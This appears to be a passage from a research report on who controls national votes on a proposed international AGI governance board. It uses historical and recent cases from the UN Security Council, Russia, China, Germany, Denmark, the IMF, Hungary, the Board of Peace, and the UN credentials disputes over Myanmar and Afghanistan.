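The Council then had eleven members and needed seven votes to pass a resolution, and any permanent member could veto. According to a Soviet government statement published by CVCE, a European history archive, the resolution received six votes plus a seventh from Nationalist China, which Moscow considered invalid. Malik could have vetoed it by attending and voting no. The Soviet government argued that the Council could not act legally without two of its permanent members, but the Council went ahead anyway, treating absence as different from a veto.

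The evidence that one man made this decision is unusually strong. In Kim and Stueck's *Did Stalin Lure the United States into the Korean War?*, the historian William Stueck writes that Stalin alone decided not to return to the Council in late June, against the advice of his top aides. Stalin didn't need their consent, though they knew about events in New York. A translation of an earlier Council resolution on Korea, preserved in the Wilson Center Digital Archive (1950), went to Stalin and other leaders on 26 June.

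His reasons are less certain. Klement Gottwald, Czechoslovakia's communist president, asked why the Soviet Union had missed the meeting. Stalin (1950) replied under a cover name in *Letter from Filipov to Soviet Ambassador in Prague*. He said he had wanted to show solidarity with communist China, expose American foolishness in refusing to seat it, deprive the Council's decisions of legitimacy and leave the Americans free to commit more foolishness. He wrote that the United States was tied down in Asia and distracted from Europe, and that a war with China would exhaust the Americans.

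Donggil Kim, a historian at Peking University, takes the letter largely at face value and concludes that Stalin wanted the United States to enter the war. He points out that North Korea was still winning when Stalin wrote it, so Stalin had little need to make excuses. Stueck reads the letter as an attempt to reassure a nervous ally. In April Stalin had told North Korea's leader that American intervention was unlikely and stressed the need for a quick victory, which suggests he preferred the Americans to stay out.

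Stueck's reading fits the sequence of events better. When Malik walked out in January, there was no war to lure anyone into, so the fourth reason can at most explain why he stayed away in June. Stalin also ordered him back in August, which would be odd if the boycott had been working as well as Stalin claimed. On either reading, the other members could not have predicted Stalin's behaviour from the Soviet Union's obvious interest in using its veto, since a ruler who ignores his advisers may give up a decisive vote as easily as abuse it.

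The effect of the missing veto is also debatable. Without a veto, the American-led force could fight in the name of the United Nations, and other countries could join more easily. But the United States was already responding militarily, so a veto might have changed the legal basis of the war more than its course.

Three months after his return, Malik voted contrary to his orders, which theories of delegation would not predict of a Soviet diplomat under Stalin. The Council was considering whether to invite communist China to discuss a report on Korea. Malik had orders to veto a British resolution if the Council rejected the Soviet one, but he voted for the British resolution. Gromyko, by then in Moscow, explained the mistake to China's premier, Zhou Enlai, in a message that the Politburo approved (*CC Politburo Decision with Approved Message from Gromyko to Roshchin*, 1950, Wilson Center Digital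 Archive). He thought Malik had been carried away by his success in getting the Americans to vote for an invitation, and had overlooked that its terms put China at a disadvantage.

Gromyko was apologising to an important ally, so he had a reason to blame Malik. But if the account is accurate, fear of a dictator did not guarantee obedience in a fast-moving meeting. Moscow could not take the vote back, so it advised China to refuse the invitation. If an AGI board voted to release model weights, a similar mistake could be permanent.

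The document also shows how official records can obscure who made a decision. The message to Zhou has a Politburo protocol number, as if the members had decided on it together. The protocol establishes that the text went through the Politburo, but not that its members could have rejected something Stalin wanted.

### Russia's abstention on Libya

By March 2011 Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, had nearly defeated a rebellion, and his forces were approaching the rebel city of Benghazi. Resolution 1973 proposed to impose a no-fly zone and authorise all necessary measures to protect civilians, short of an occupation. The UN Charter requires the "concurring votes of the permanent members" for such a resolution (Reire 2021, *China's Voting Practice at the UN Security Council*), but in practice the Security Council does not count an abstention as a veto. Russia and China abstained on 17 March, as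 did Germany, India and Brazil, and the resolution passed.

Dmitry Medvedev was president at the time, and Vladimir Putin, his predecessor, was prime minister. On 21 March Putin called the resolution "defective and flawed" and compared it to a medieval call for a crusade, as The Moscow Times' *Putin Rips 'Medieval Crusade' in Libya* (2011) reported. Within hours Medvedev called such language unacceptable. He told reporters that Russia had deliberately not used its veto and that the foreign ministry had acted on his instructions, according to Interfax's *Expressions like "crusades" unacceptable with respect to situation in Libya* (2011).

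Accounts differ on how many people Medvedev consulted. Gabuev and Solovyov (2011), in *Russia Oppresses Its Libya*, an article in the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*, cited informed sources who said that he had at one point leaned towards voting yes, while the foreign ministry discussed a veto. On this account the abstention was a compromise, though the Kremlin denied any disagreement. OSW's *Russia on the military intervention in Libya* (2011), an analysis from a Polish research institute, suggested that the decision might have been hasty, with little consultation, and that Medvedev had therefore made it himself.

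Vysotsky and Volkov (2015) argue in *Abstention and its Consequences* that one man or a very narrow circle makes Russia's key foreign-policy decisions, while the foreign ministry plays a purely technical role. Volkov knew the ministry from working there, but he may also have wanted to clear it of blame for a decision he considered a mistake.

Moscow dismissed Vladimir Chamov, its ambassador to Libya, shortly before the vote, after he had sent unwelcome reports. Gabuev and Solovyov's sources said that the Kremlin, not the ministry, made the decision because it thought he was representing Gaddafi's interests. Vysotsky and Volkov agree that his embassy's reports strongly favoured Gaddafi, but they add that the ministry responded to the dismissal by trying to guess the Kremlin's mood instead of stating its own opinion. Even a justified dismissal can therefore make officials less honest in advising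 the person who controls a vote.

Russia's parliament had no part in the decision. The Moscow News reported that members of a Duma committee had to hurriedly rewrite a statement on Libya because of the conflicting remarks. On 23 March the Duma approved the decision not to veto but called for an end to the fighting, partly backing each leader.

The abstention is hard to explain if Russia was a personalist regime under Putin, because it went ahead although he disliked it. Perhaps the power to instruct the delegate belonged to the president's office and Medvedev used it. Putin said as much the day after their quarrel, when he told journalists that the president was in charge of foreign policy, according to RFE/RL. Alternatively, Putin may have been able to stop the abstention but not thought Libya worth a confrontation. Some of the quarrel may also have been for show, since Cimmino (2011), in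 *Moscow's Perspectives on War in Libya*, expected the issue to figure in the 2012 presidential election.

The evidence doesn't settle this, because nobody has shown that Putin tried to stop the vote and failed. A rumour about an earlier vote is a reason for caution. In 2008, Russia vetoed sanctions against Zimbabwe shortly after Medvedev had supported criticism of Zimbabwe's government at a G8 summit, and Western commentators suspected that Putin had overruled him. A simpler explanation, given in an article in Russia in Global Affairs, is that the summit had proposed political censure, while the resolution would have imposed harsh economic sanctions that Russia was never prepared to approve.

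Vysotsky and Volkov say that the success of Gaddafi's offensive depended entirely on Moscow, because the Council could not have approved the air campaign if Russia had vetoed it instead of abstaining. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether he would have regained lasting control. Russia then turned against similar resolutions. In May 2011 Medvedev said of a resolution on Syria, "I will not support such a resolution" (Interfax, *Russia will not support UN resolution on Syria*), and in October Russia vetoed one. Medvedev defended that veto by warning of a repeat of Libya (The Moscow Times, *Medvedev Defends Veto of UN Resolution on Syria*, 2011).

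The same president had therefore permitted one intervention and, within seven months, blocked a resolution he feared would lead to another. This reversal would not show up in studies that look for changes in voting after a new leader takes power. The reversal also suggests that an AGI board could lose a ruler's cooperation if the other members went beyond a decision he had reluctantly allowed.

### How China decides

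China is formally a party regime, so its UN delegate should answer to a collective principal. Public statements are little help in testing this. When the delegate, Fu Cong, explained China's votes on Ukraine in February 2025, he said that they reflected its "consistent principles" (Fu (2025), in *Explanation of Vote by China's Permanent Representative to the UN*, gives the text). Several bodies stand between him and the top of the Party:

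- **The foreign ministry** manages China's diplomats and presumably sends most instructions. But it is not the pivotal institution in foreign policy, as Tsang and Cheung, in *From Hide and Bide to Loud and Proud*, an extract from their 2026 book, point out.
- **The Central Foreign Affairs Commission** is a Party body that Xi Jinping chairs. Cabestan (2022), in *Statement for the Record*, calls it the most important body for formulating and debating foreign policy. Xi upgraded it from a "leadership small group" in 2018.
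- **The Central National Security Commission**, which Xi created in 2013 and also chairs, covers domestic and external security. Sun (2022) notes that its members outrank those of the foreign affairs commission.
- **The Politburo Standing Committee** is the Party's highest group of leaders. An older Chatham House account describes its seven members as deliberating on critical decisions after seeking advice from ministries.

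A vote on an AGI system would concern both diplomacy and security, so both commissions could claim it. Xi chairs both.

The foreign ministry and the Party's foreign-policy staff now also have the same head. Wang Yi is foreign minister, a Politburo member and head of the foreign affairs commission's office. He is the first person in modern Chinese history to hold all three posts at once, according to QOSHE's *When Wang Yi Speaks, It's Not Just China's Foreign Minister Talking* (2026), a copy of an article from The Diplomat. The arrangement began by accident in 2023, when Qin Gang lost the job of foreign minister after 207 days. Before then, foreign governments knew that a more senior official might overrule the minister. Different parts of the system now have less room to interpret a policy differently, but the article argues that the arrangement also makes Chinese diplomacy more rigid.

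Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, had less freedom. Brookings' *Chinese National Security Decision-Making* describes a system in which strategically important decisions required consensus among the top leaders. Under such a rule, Hu could not have ordered a yes vote on a major question without his colleagues' agreement. He may have been able to order a no vote alone, since a consensus requirement makes it easy to block action.

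Many scholars think this collective system has largely disappeared. Shirk (2018), in *China in Xi's "New Era"*, described a return to personalistic rule after Deng Xiaoping's attempt to institutionalise collective leadership failed to stop Xi from taking control. USIP (2023) found that personal loyalty to Xi had become the most important political principle for members of the Politburo, including its Standing Committee. McGregor, in *The World According to Xi Jinping*, says Xi has greater command over the Politburo than any leader since Mao Zedong. Yun Sun cites the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, as an example of a foreign-policy decision that Xi made personally.

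Another Chatham House paper argues against treating China as a single actor, because this overlooks how officials and agencies bargain as they plan and carry out policy. This is consistent with the claim that Xi is dominant. Officials can bargain over hundreds of questions that never reach him, and over how to present the ones that do, but he could still settle any of them himself.

In June 2025 some observers thought the Party might be restraining Xi. The Politburo, with Xi presiding, reviewed new rules for the Party's central commissions. Xinhua's *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting to review work regulations on decision-making, deliberation* (2025) presented the rules as a way to strengthen centralised leadership. The Jamestown Foundation's *Divergent Implications for Xi's Power From New Party Regulations* set out two readings. If Xi remained supreme, the rules would tighten his control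 over the Party and the state. But they might instead mean that other leaders were forcing him to follow formal procedures. Bishop (2025), in *June Politburo meeting and study session*, doubted that the rules were a check on Xi and thought they would probably help him get his decisions carried out.

Later events favour Bishop's view. Brookings' *Xi's party* (2026), published in October, says that Xi's purges had swept through the Party elite, which would be surprising if his colleagues had gained the power to restrain him. In November the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Xi Jinping Has Made His Government Afraid to Govern* (2026), reported that fear of purges had left parts of the government increasingly unable to conduct even basic diplomacy without explicit direction from the top. Some officials were hiding bad news from Xi, and others were inventing good news. The newspaper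 relied on government advisers and former officials, some of whom may have grievances, but its account fits the other evidence.

Xi can therefore probably use China's vote as he likes on any question he cares about. But no one person can follow every item on an international board's agenda. If Chinese officials were afraid to act without him, their delegate might ask to postpone decisions or refuse to compromise only because no instructions had arrived. The other members could mistake this for opposition.

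Bad information could also produce a mistaken veto. Burdette, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding China's National Security Decisionmaking*, divide any government's decision into the information its leaders receive, how they analyse it and who has authority to decide. In October 2020 Chinese officials feared that the United States might provoke a war to influence its presidential election. The fear was baseless, but so strong that senior American officials had to reassure them. On an AGI board, a direct line to the ruler or his closest advisers might do more to correct such an error than a long debate with his delegate.

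Elected leaders can have similar problems. In ChinaTalk's *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking*, the political scientist Tyler Jost discusses how leaders cut themselves off from their own sources of information. His examples include Lyndon Johnson's conduct of the Vietnam War as well as decisions by Mao and Deng.

### How representative the cases are

The Soviet and Russian evidence supports the claim that one man could decide alone. Stalin had the final word on the Soviet position in late 1946 and on the boycott in June 1950, and Medvedev said the decision on Libya was his. Others influenced what these leaders wanted or knew. Molotov drafted proposals, and Russia's foreign ministry may have helped turn a yes on Libya into an abstention. But there is no sign that any of the three decisions needed another person's consent. The exception is Malik's vote as Soviet delegate in November 1950. He departed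 from his orders, but no institution had restrained Stalin.

These cases are a poor guide to how often rulers decide votes personally. The 1946 cables come from Stalin's own files, so they concern matters that he handled. A vote that a deputy minister settled without consulting him would not appear in them. The Libyan decision became public because two leaders quarrelled openly, which they seldom did.

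A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. If a ruler personally decides 5 of every 100 votes, and historians eventually find good evidence about 80 percent of those but only 2 percent of the others, they will have documented about six votes, four of which the ruler decided. Personal decisions would then make up two-thirds of the documented votes, but only one in twenty of all votes.

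The people who left the evidence also had their own motives. Medvedev was defending his authority against Putin when he stressed that he had given the instruction himself, and Stalin described his boycott as a success to an ally who had questioned it. A leader who wanted to avoid blame might instead have said that his diplomats made the decision.

The bias is less serious for the votes that matter most on an AGI board. Rulers seem to intervene when a decision affects their security or their relations with a great power, and choosing whom an AGI obeys would affect both. These cases are therefore better evidence about that choice than about the board's annual budget, which a ruler might leave to officials for years.

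## Elected governments' seats in practice: parliaments, courts and presidents

Who controls an elected government's vote is often partly public, because a law or parliamentary procedure sets out whose consent the delegate needs. Historians needed private cables to find out who controlled Soviet votes under Stalin. The rules for elected governments vary widely. German law forbids the finance minister to approve certain loans before parliament does. At the other extreme, an organisation founded in January 2026 gives Donald Trump a veto that he could keep after his presidency ends.

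### Germany, where silence means no

The European Stability Mechanism (ESM) is a fund that the euro countries created by treaty in 2012 to lend to members in financial trouble. Finance ministers sit on its Board of Governors, and each country's votes are proportional to its share of the capital, which is 27.1 percent for Germany. Under the voting rules described in a judgment by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2012), aid requires unanimity among the members voting, so any of them can veto it. Some other decisions require 80 percent of the votes cast. Germany can normally block those alone too, because the other members together have less than 73 percent.

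The Bundestag, Germany's elected chamber, controls how the minister uses this power. Under its *Act on Financial Participation in the European Stability Mechanism* (2012), the German representative may approve an aid programme, or abstain, only after the full chamber has voted in favour. Without that approval, he must reject the proposal. He must also take part in the Mechanism's vote, because unanimity covers only the members that take part, and a minister could otherwise let a loan through by staying away.

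The requirements are weaker for less important decisions. The Bundestag's Budget Committee must approve significant changes to the terms of an existing programme, and the representative must again vote no without that approval. For the payment of individual instalments, the government only has to involve the committee and consider its opinion.

The Act also lets a small panel from the Budget Committee exercise parliament's rights, including the power to refuse, if the fund plans to buy government bonds and publicity would defeat the purpose. Every parliamentary group must be able to have a member on the panel. If the panel rejects the government's claim that the matter is secret, the decision returns to the full chamber or the committee. The panel must report to the Bundestag once the need for secrecy has passed. An AGI board would often face the same problem, because a parliament could not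 openly debate a weakness in a model's safeguards.

The Constitutional Court had laid down the principle behind the Act in September 2011. It reasoned that citizens' right to vote in Bundestag elections would mean little if the Bundestag no longer decided what the state raises and spends. The Bundestag therefore may not give those decisions away, even voluntarily. It must approve every large international aid measure individually and remain "the master of its decisions", which requires full information from the government. The Court bases these rules on principles that even a constitutional amendment cannot remove, so a chancellor with a large majority could not have parliament vote away its own role.

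In 2012 more than 11,700 people and the parliamentary group of the Left party asked the Court to temporarily stop Germany from ratifying the ESM treaty. The Court refused but set two conditions. Nobody could interpret the treaty as raising Germany's liability above its agreed share, about €190 billion, without the German representative's consent. The fund's secrecy rules also could not keep parliament from being fully informed. *Yes, but one more thing*, an article in the German Law Journal, describes this as a "yes, but" pattern.

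The judges largely left parliament to decide how much financial risk to accept, and said they would step in only if it manifestly overstepped extreme limits. In October 2022 the Federal Constitutional Court (2022) dismissed a complaint by six Bundestag members who feared that an amendment to the treaty would mean a loss of control.

The Act sets out when this delegate may vote yes, but it doesn't require him to do so once the Bundestag has agreed, so the government can apparently still refuse. The government can also usually get approval easily, since it normally has a majority in the Bundestag.

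A more serious limitation for an AGI board is that the Court based its argument about aid on money. A vote to change a model spec might cost Germany nothing, in which case the Bundestag would probably need a new law to gain the same control over it.

### Denmark, where silence means yes

Danish ministers also consult parliament before important votes in the European Union, but they can proceed unless a majority opposes them. When Denmark joined the EU's predecessor, the European Economic Community, in 1973, its terms of accession required the government to report to parliament, according to Dizie's *Commissione per gli affari europei del Parlamento danese*. Today a minister who wants to agree to an EU proposal with a major impact on Denmark first takes a negotiating position to parliament's European Affairs Committee.

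According to the Danish Parliament's *The European Affairs Committee*, the committee takes no formal vote on a minister's mandate. Its chair counts the members who object, weighting each party by its seats in the full parliament, and the minister has a mandate unless the objectors represent a majority.

Suppose that parties with 60 of the 179 seats support the minister, parties with 70 object and the rest raise no objection. The minister gets his mandate because the objectors are 20 seats short of a majority. In an ordinary vote, he would have lost 70 to 60. The rule suits a country whose governments often lack a majority. The opposition parties can still stop such a government if they unite, so the procedure is more than a formality.

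A mandate sets limits for an ongoing negotiation, and the minister can accept any compromise within them. This partly offsets the executive advantages that Moravcsik describes. But the government decides which proposals are important enough to need a mandate. It also chooses when to ask for one, as the Danish parliament's representative to the EU explained in the French Senate's *How to make parliamentary scrutiny more effective?*. If a minister asks late, the other governments may already have settled most of the text.

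### Congress and the International Monetary Fund

The United States has between 16 and 17 percent of the votes at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), so it can veto the most important changes, which need 85 percent. Which part of the US government controls that veto depends on the decision.

An executive director represents the United States on the board that handles the Fund's daily business. The director takes instructions from the Treasury secretary, and Congress has passed many laws dictating those instructions. One requires the director to oppose loans to governments that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism. Congress can thus decide how the United States votes, but that vote often can't block a loan, because approval needs only a simple majority.

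Congress has much more control over changes to the Fund itself. A member's quota is its financial stake, which also determines most of its votes. Under the U.S. Code's *Congressional authorization needed for certain actions*, no one, including the president, may consent to a change in the American quota unless Congress authorises it by law.

In 2010 the Fund's members agreed on a package that would double total quotas and give emerging economies a larger share. The Obama administration supported it. According to the Congressional Research Service (2015), which advises Congress, the quota increase needed the consent of members with 70 percent of the quotas, which members could reach without the United States. But the increase could take effect only once members had also approved changes to the Fund's governance. Those changes needed the approval of three-fifths of the 188 members, with 85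 percent of the votes, and the 187 members other than the United States together held less than 85 percent.

Congress did not authorise American consent until December 2015. For five years it blocked the reform by leaving it out of the laws it passed, without having to vote it down. Other governments could not get past this by persuading the president, because he already agreed with them. He could have refused the package on his own, but he needed Congress's authorisation to accept it, even though his own officials had negotiated it.

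The same thing has happened under a very different president. In 2023 the Fund approved another quota increase, of 50 percent. By October 2025, 132 members had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent under the 16th GRQ*. In its budget request for 2026, the Trump administration asked Congress to approve the increase, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*. But Reuters' *IMF's Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure 'scary' lending firepower* (2026) reported in April that the Fund's managing director was still hoping for Congress's approval. The Fund extended its deadline again in May. In June a draft amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) would have allowed the United States to consent.

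The Congressional Research Service noted in July 2025 that the law has no specific provision on leaving the Fund, which a member can do by written notice. A president who needs Congress's approval to increase the American stake may therefore be able to give it up entirely on his own.

### Hungary before and after Viktor Orbán

The EU needs the agreement of all 27 member governments to admit a new member or impose sanctions. Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister for 16 years, used his veto more aggressively than any other leader. V-Dem had classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy for years, although it still held elections that the opposition could win.

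Ukraine's application to join was his most prominent target. Candidate countries negotiate in six groups of topics, called clusters, and every member must agree to open each one. The talks formally began in June 2024, but Hungary kept all six clusters closed for about two years. The official reason, according to RFE/RL, was an alleged lack of rights for Ukraine's Hungarian minority. Moldova could not proceed either, because the EU had linked the two applications.

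Orbán could also give way quickly. In December 2023, after insisting that Ukraine was not ready for talks, he stood aside at the last minute and let the other leaders approve them, as DW reported.

Hungarians voted Viktor Orbán out on 12 April 2026. Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats in parliament (Rácz, 2026, *What Péter Magyar means for Ukraine*), and Magyar took office on 9 May. The table shows how Hungary's position changed during the year.

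| Date in 2026 | Prime minister | Hungary's position |
|---|---|---|
| Until mid-April | Orbán | Blocks all six clusters, a €90 billion loan to Ukraine and new sanctions on Russia |
| Late April | Orbán, after his defeat | Accepts the loan and the sanctions |
| June and July | Magyar | Accepts the first two clusters |
| September | Magyar | Blocks further progress |
| October | Magyar | Accepts two more clusters and blocks the last two |
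| 20 November | Magyar | Drops its objections to the last two |

The first change came while Orbán was still in office. He had blocked the loan because, he said, Ukraine was refusing to repair a pipeline that carried Russian oil to Hungary. The pipeline was working again ten days after the election, and he dropped the veto, according to the International Bar Association's *Hungary's 'second return to Europe' is a boost for EU project*. Perhaps the repair satisfied him, or perhaps the veto was no longer useful to him once he had lost.

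The clusters provide better evidence. Liboreiro, Vakulina and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the deal that lifted Hungary's veto on Ukraine's EU accession*, interviewed officials and diplomats about the decision of 3 June. Hungarian and Ukrainian negotiators had agreed on minority rights at a technical level, but one diplomat said the deal "went all the way to the top". Magyar approved it personally in Paris after meeting the French president. In Brussels, the ambassador chairing a meeting of the member states then asked whether anyone objected. Nobody did, which ended the two-year veto. Their account mentions no vote in Hungary's parliament.

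Just before the breakthrough, a Ukrainian deputy prime minister said Ukraine was offering Magyar what it had offered Orbán. If so, a new leader was enough to change Hungary's vote from no to yes. But Magyar boasted that he had won in three weeks what Orbán had failed to get in ten years, which suggests a better offer. Both men had reasons to describe the deal as they did. On 29 May the EU had also agreed to release €16.4 billion for Hungary that it had frozen over democratic backsliding. Magyar and the president of the European Commission denied any link to the veto, although the diplomat thought the money had helped.

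Magyar then used the veto himself within four months of taking office (Euronews, *Another Hungarian veto slows Ukraine's EU accession process*, 2026). In October Hungary accepted two more clusters after Ukraine changed its rules on minority languages, but it refused the rest (Zoria, *Ukraine's last two EU negotiation blocks stay shut*, 2026). Diplomats told the Kyiv Independent that Hungary had given no reason, and they suspected that the new government did not want to look too soft on Ukraine at home (relayed by PRO TV Chișinău, *Ungaria renunță la obiecții și permite avansarea negocierilor de aderare la UE*, 2026).

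Hungary's vote changed substantially after the election, but more slowly than it would have if only Orbán had wanted the obstruction. Parties across Hungarian politics are concerned about the Hungarian minority, and so were many of the voters Magyar had needed, so he faced some of the same pressure.

Hungary's next decision may be even slower. Magyar has promised a referendum on Ukraine's eventual membership (Euromaidan Press, 2026), which would let millions of voters stop the process at the end. Marija (2026) points out in *Hungary plans to withdraw its blockade of Ukraine's EU accession talks* that even after all the clusters are opened, member governments would have more than a hundred further opportunities to block Ukraine's progress.

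The other members limited the damage from Orbán's veto while it lasted. The European Commission gave Ukraine and Moldova the benchmarks for all six negotiating clusters before the first had formally opened, so both could start changing their laws (OSW, *Ukraine and Moldova launch EU accession negotiations*, 2026). An AGI project could similarly test a disputed correction to a model while one member still refused to approve it. But it could not deploy the correction without that member's approval, just as the EU could not admit Ukraine over Orbán's veto.

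The New Union Post (2026) reported that, after Orbán's defeat, the European Commission's president proposed majority voting in foreign policy to prevent such blockages. That change would require every government's consent.

### The Board of Peace

The Trump administration launched the Board of Peace on 22 January 2026 to help oversee the reconstruction of Gaza and perhaps work on other conflicts. Under its charter, published in The Times of Israel (Magid 2026, *Full text*), each member state has one vote, and a majority of those present and voting decides. On an ordinary board, these rules would give no member a veto.

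The Board of Peace's charter makes each decision "subject to the approval of the Chairman". It names Donald Trump as the first chairman and has him "separately" represent the United States. Just Security's *Establishing the Board of Peace* (2026), a legal analysis, concludes that he appears able to veto any decision and to remain chairman after his presidency. He names his own successor and would leave only if he resigned or the Executive Board unanimously found him incapacitated. Such a finding is unlikely in most circumstances because he chooses that board's members and can remove them.

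If Trump is still chairman in the spring of 2029, after his presidential term has ended, his successor would presumably cast the United States' vote, because the charter requires heads of state or government to represent their countries. Even if the new president and every other member voted yes, Trump could still veto the decision, since the American election would not have removed him as chairman.

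An amendment could not easily fix this, because changes to the governance chapter need the support of every member state and the chairman's confirmation. The chairman is also the final authority on what the charter means, including what it says about his own powers.

The chairman also decides which states to invite, and he withdrew Canada's invitation after a speech by its prime minister. He can expel a member unless two-thirds of the member states object. Members serve for up to three years unless he renews their terms, but the limit does not apply to a state that contributes more than $1 billion in the first year. A delegate who expects to need a renewal therefore has a reason to vote as the chairman wishes.

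The rules on joining also put some elected governments at a disadvantage, because they must wait for their parliaments to ratify the charter before they can vote, while a king who needs nobody's consent can vote from the first day. A state that must ratify at home is expected to apply the charter provisionally in the meantime. If its law does not allow that, it can take part before ratifying only with the chairman's agreement and without a vote.

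The founders' preamble calls for "a more nimble and effective international peace-building body" and for the courage to depart from institutions that have too often failed. The argument has some force. Majority voting removes the vetoes that paralyse the UN Security Council, and the chairman can apparently issue his own directives without waiting for a meeting. Members can leave immediately, their financial contributions are voluntary, and the Board cannot make them join a mission. The Security Council endorsed the Board's role in Gaza until the end of 2027, and as many as 35 countries may have signed the charter.

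These safeguards protect the member states better than the people affected by the Board's work. A government that dislikes a decision about Gaza can withdraw, but Gaza's residents remain subject to it. An AGI project's decisions would likewise affect people everywhere, including those whose governments had left. Speed also depends on the chairman, who can hurry a decision through or hold it up indefinitely. The members have no regular way to overrule him.

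Congress has little power over the Board of Peace. According to Just Security's *Expert Q&A on the Charter of the Board of Peace* (2026), the president could plausibly join without congressional approval because the charter demands so little of members. Congress would probably have to approve any American funding, and the Board would need legislation to receive legal immunities in the United States. Congress could therefore deny the Board money, but it could not instruct the chairman or remove him.

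### Regime type or legal constraint

The cases differ most in what is needed for a yes and in what happens if parliament does nothing.

| Decision | Who must agree to a yes | If parliament does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| ESM aid, Germany | Government and Bundestag | Germany votes no |
| Major EU proposals, Denmark | Government, with no parliamentary majority against it | The minister may vote yes |
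| IMF quota changes, United States | President and Congress | The United States cannot consent |
| UN General Assembly, United States | President | The president decides |
| Ukraine's clusters, Hungary | Prime minister, as far as the reports show | The prime minister decides |
| Board of Peace | A majority of members, and the chairman | The chairman can still approve or refuse |

Legal constraint predicts how freely a government can approve something new better than regime type does. The United States shows this most clearly because its regime type is the same in every row. Obama could not accept the IMF package without Congress, yet in 2025 Trump reversed American votes in the General Assembly within five weeks of taking office. A statute covers IMF quotas, but there is no equivalent for Assembly resolutions.

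Constitutional principle made the German rule harder to remove, and Denmark's frequent minority governments gave its committee real influence. In both countries the government also had to share information early enough for parliament to use it. This matters because a right to consent has little effect if ministers control when legislators hear about a proposal.

Legal constraints made much less difference when a government wanted to refuse, because no parliament in these cases forced an unwilling government to vote yes. The leaders differ in how quickly somebody can replace them. The Bundestag can elect a new chancellor at any time, while Hungarians waited for an election to remove Orbán. Americans cannot vote Trump out of the chairmanship of the Board of Peace.

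The six decisions were chosen to show a wide range, so they cannot establish how common each arrangement is. Regime type may well matter more in a larger sample, because it affects whether leaders obey the laws that bind them. The German Act works because the minister expects independent courts to enforce it and because voters choose the Bundestag. A dictator could adopt the same law and still control his country's vote if he controlled the judges and chose the members of parliament.

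## Whether an unelected ruler may cast a people's vote: law and ethics

A dictator may control his country's vote without having the right to cast it, but international law rarely makes that right depend on elections. Article 2(1) of the UN Charter bases the organisation on the "sovereign equality" of its member states, and Article 18 gives each one a single vote in the General Assembly. Neither article requires a member's government to be democratic.

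If every country on the board has an equal vote, people in small countries have much more voting power than people in large ones. A country of 3.4 million would have 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States, which has about 340 million. MacAskill and Hadshar find such disparities arbitrary and undemocratic.

Sovereign equality does not require states to give each other equal votes in every organization they set up. UN members accepted the Security Council's vetoes by treaty, as IMF members accepted weighted voting, and they remain equal in law. The founders of an AGI project could therefore weight the votes or admit only democracies, since no state has a right to join. They could not legally bind the states they left out, because a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. But if the project became a de facto world government, the excluded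 states would have no means of enforcing their right not to be bound.

### Why control usually decides

Lawyers have traditionally accepted the signature of whoever has effective control of a state, meaning whoever governs its territory and is generally obeyed there. In 1923 William Howard Taft, the US chief justice, arbitrated a dispute between Britain and Costa Rica over contracts made under Federico Tinoco, who had taken power in a coup and fallen two years later. Taft held that Tinoco's government could bind Costa Rica, even though Britain had never recognised it, because it had actually governed the country.

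The rule is practical because a government in control can carry out what it promises, while an exiled one cannot. It also gives powerful states less excuse to declare a government illegitimate whenever they want a different one. But the philosopher Thomas Pogge argued in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) that the rule makes coups more rewarding, because anyone who seizes power can borrow money and sell natural resources in the country's name. A seat on an AGI board would add to the reward.

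Just Security's *How can the Taliban be prevented from representing Afghanistan* describes a 1950 legal memorandum that proposed a test for choosing between rival governments. UN members would ask whether the new government had effective authority in the territory and whether most of the population habitually obeyed it. The United Nations has never formally adopted this test. Later in 1950, the General Assembly chose a vaguer standard. When two authorities claim one seat, members should consider the Charter's purposes and principles and "the circumstances of each case". They may therefore take a government's conduct into account, but they do not have to.

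### Myanmar and Afghanistan

Delegates to the General Assembly need credentials signed by their head of state, head of government or foreign minister. A committee of nine states examines them. By custom, China, Russia and the United States are always members, and the other six change every session. The Assembly makes the final decision by majority vote. Until then, rule 29 of its procedure lets a delegate whose credentials are challenged keep the seat, with full rights. A committee that cannot agree can therefore keep a new ruler's delegate out by postponing its decision.

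Myanmar's generals have failed to get their country's UN seat. They overthrew an elected government in February 2021 and dismissed its UN ambassador, Kyaw Moe Tun, that month. They said he had failed to follow instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Myanmar government revokes status and seeks action against UN envoy* (2026). He stayed, and now represents the National Unity Government, which opposes the military. In September 2026 the military-backed government announced that it had revoked his status. It wants to replace him with Aung Thurein, a former colonel.

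DVB's *Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun retains Myanmar’s seat at the United Nations* (2026) reported that the committee deferred its decision again on 2 December 2026, which leaves Kyaw Moe Tun in the seat. China and Russia sit on the committee and, according to a Burmese-language report by Radio Free Asia (2026), back the military-appointed government, but they did not get him removed. In Burma Campaign UK's *UNGA Keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun* (2026), 191 organisations welcomed the outcome, saying it kept the true voice of Myanmar's peoples at the UN.

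In principal-agent terms, the generals are not this delegate's principal, because they cannot recall him. A recall takes effect only if the organisation accepts the replacement, so other states have denied the generals control of the vote without having to decide who governs Myanmar.

The Taliban, who took Kabul in August 2021, have a similar problem. Arab News reported that year that they said they met all the requirements for recognition as a government, but the fallen republic's diplomats still occupy Afghanistan's UN seat. In November 2024 the Credentials Committee had letters from both sides naming different delegates, and it postponed the matter without a vote, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Credentials Committee* (2024). The Afghan ambassador Andisha (2026) noted in *A System Working* that the Taliban still had no seat in August 2026. *Tahawol* (2026), a discussion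 programme on Ariana News, was still describing a deadlock on 28 November 2026.

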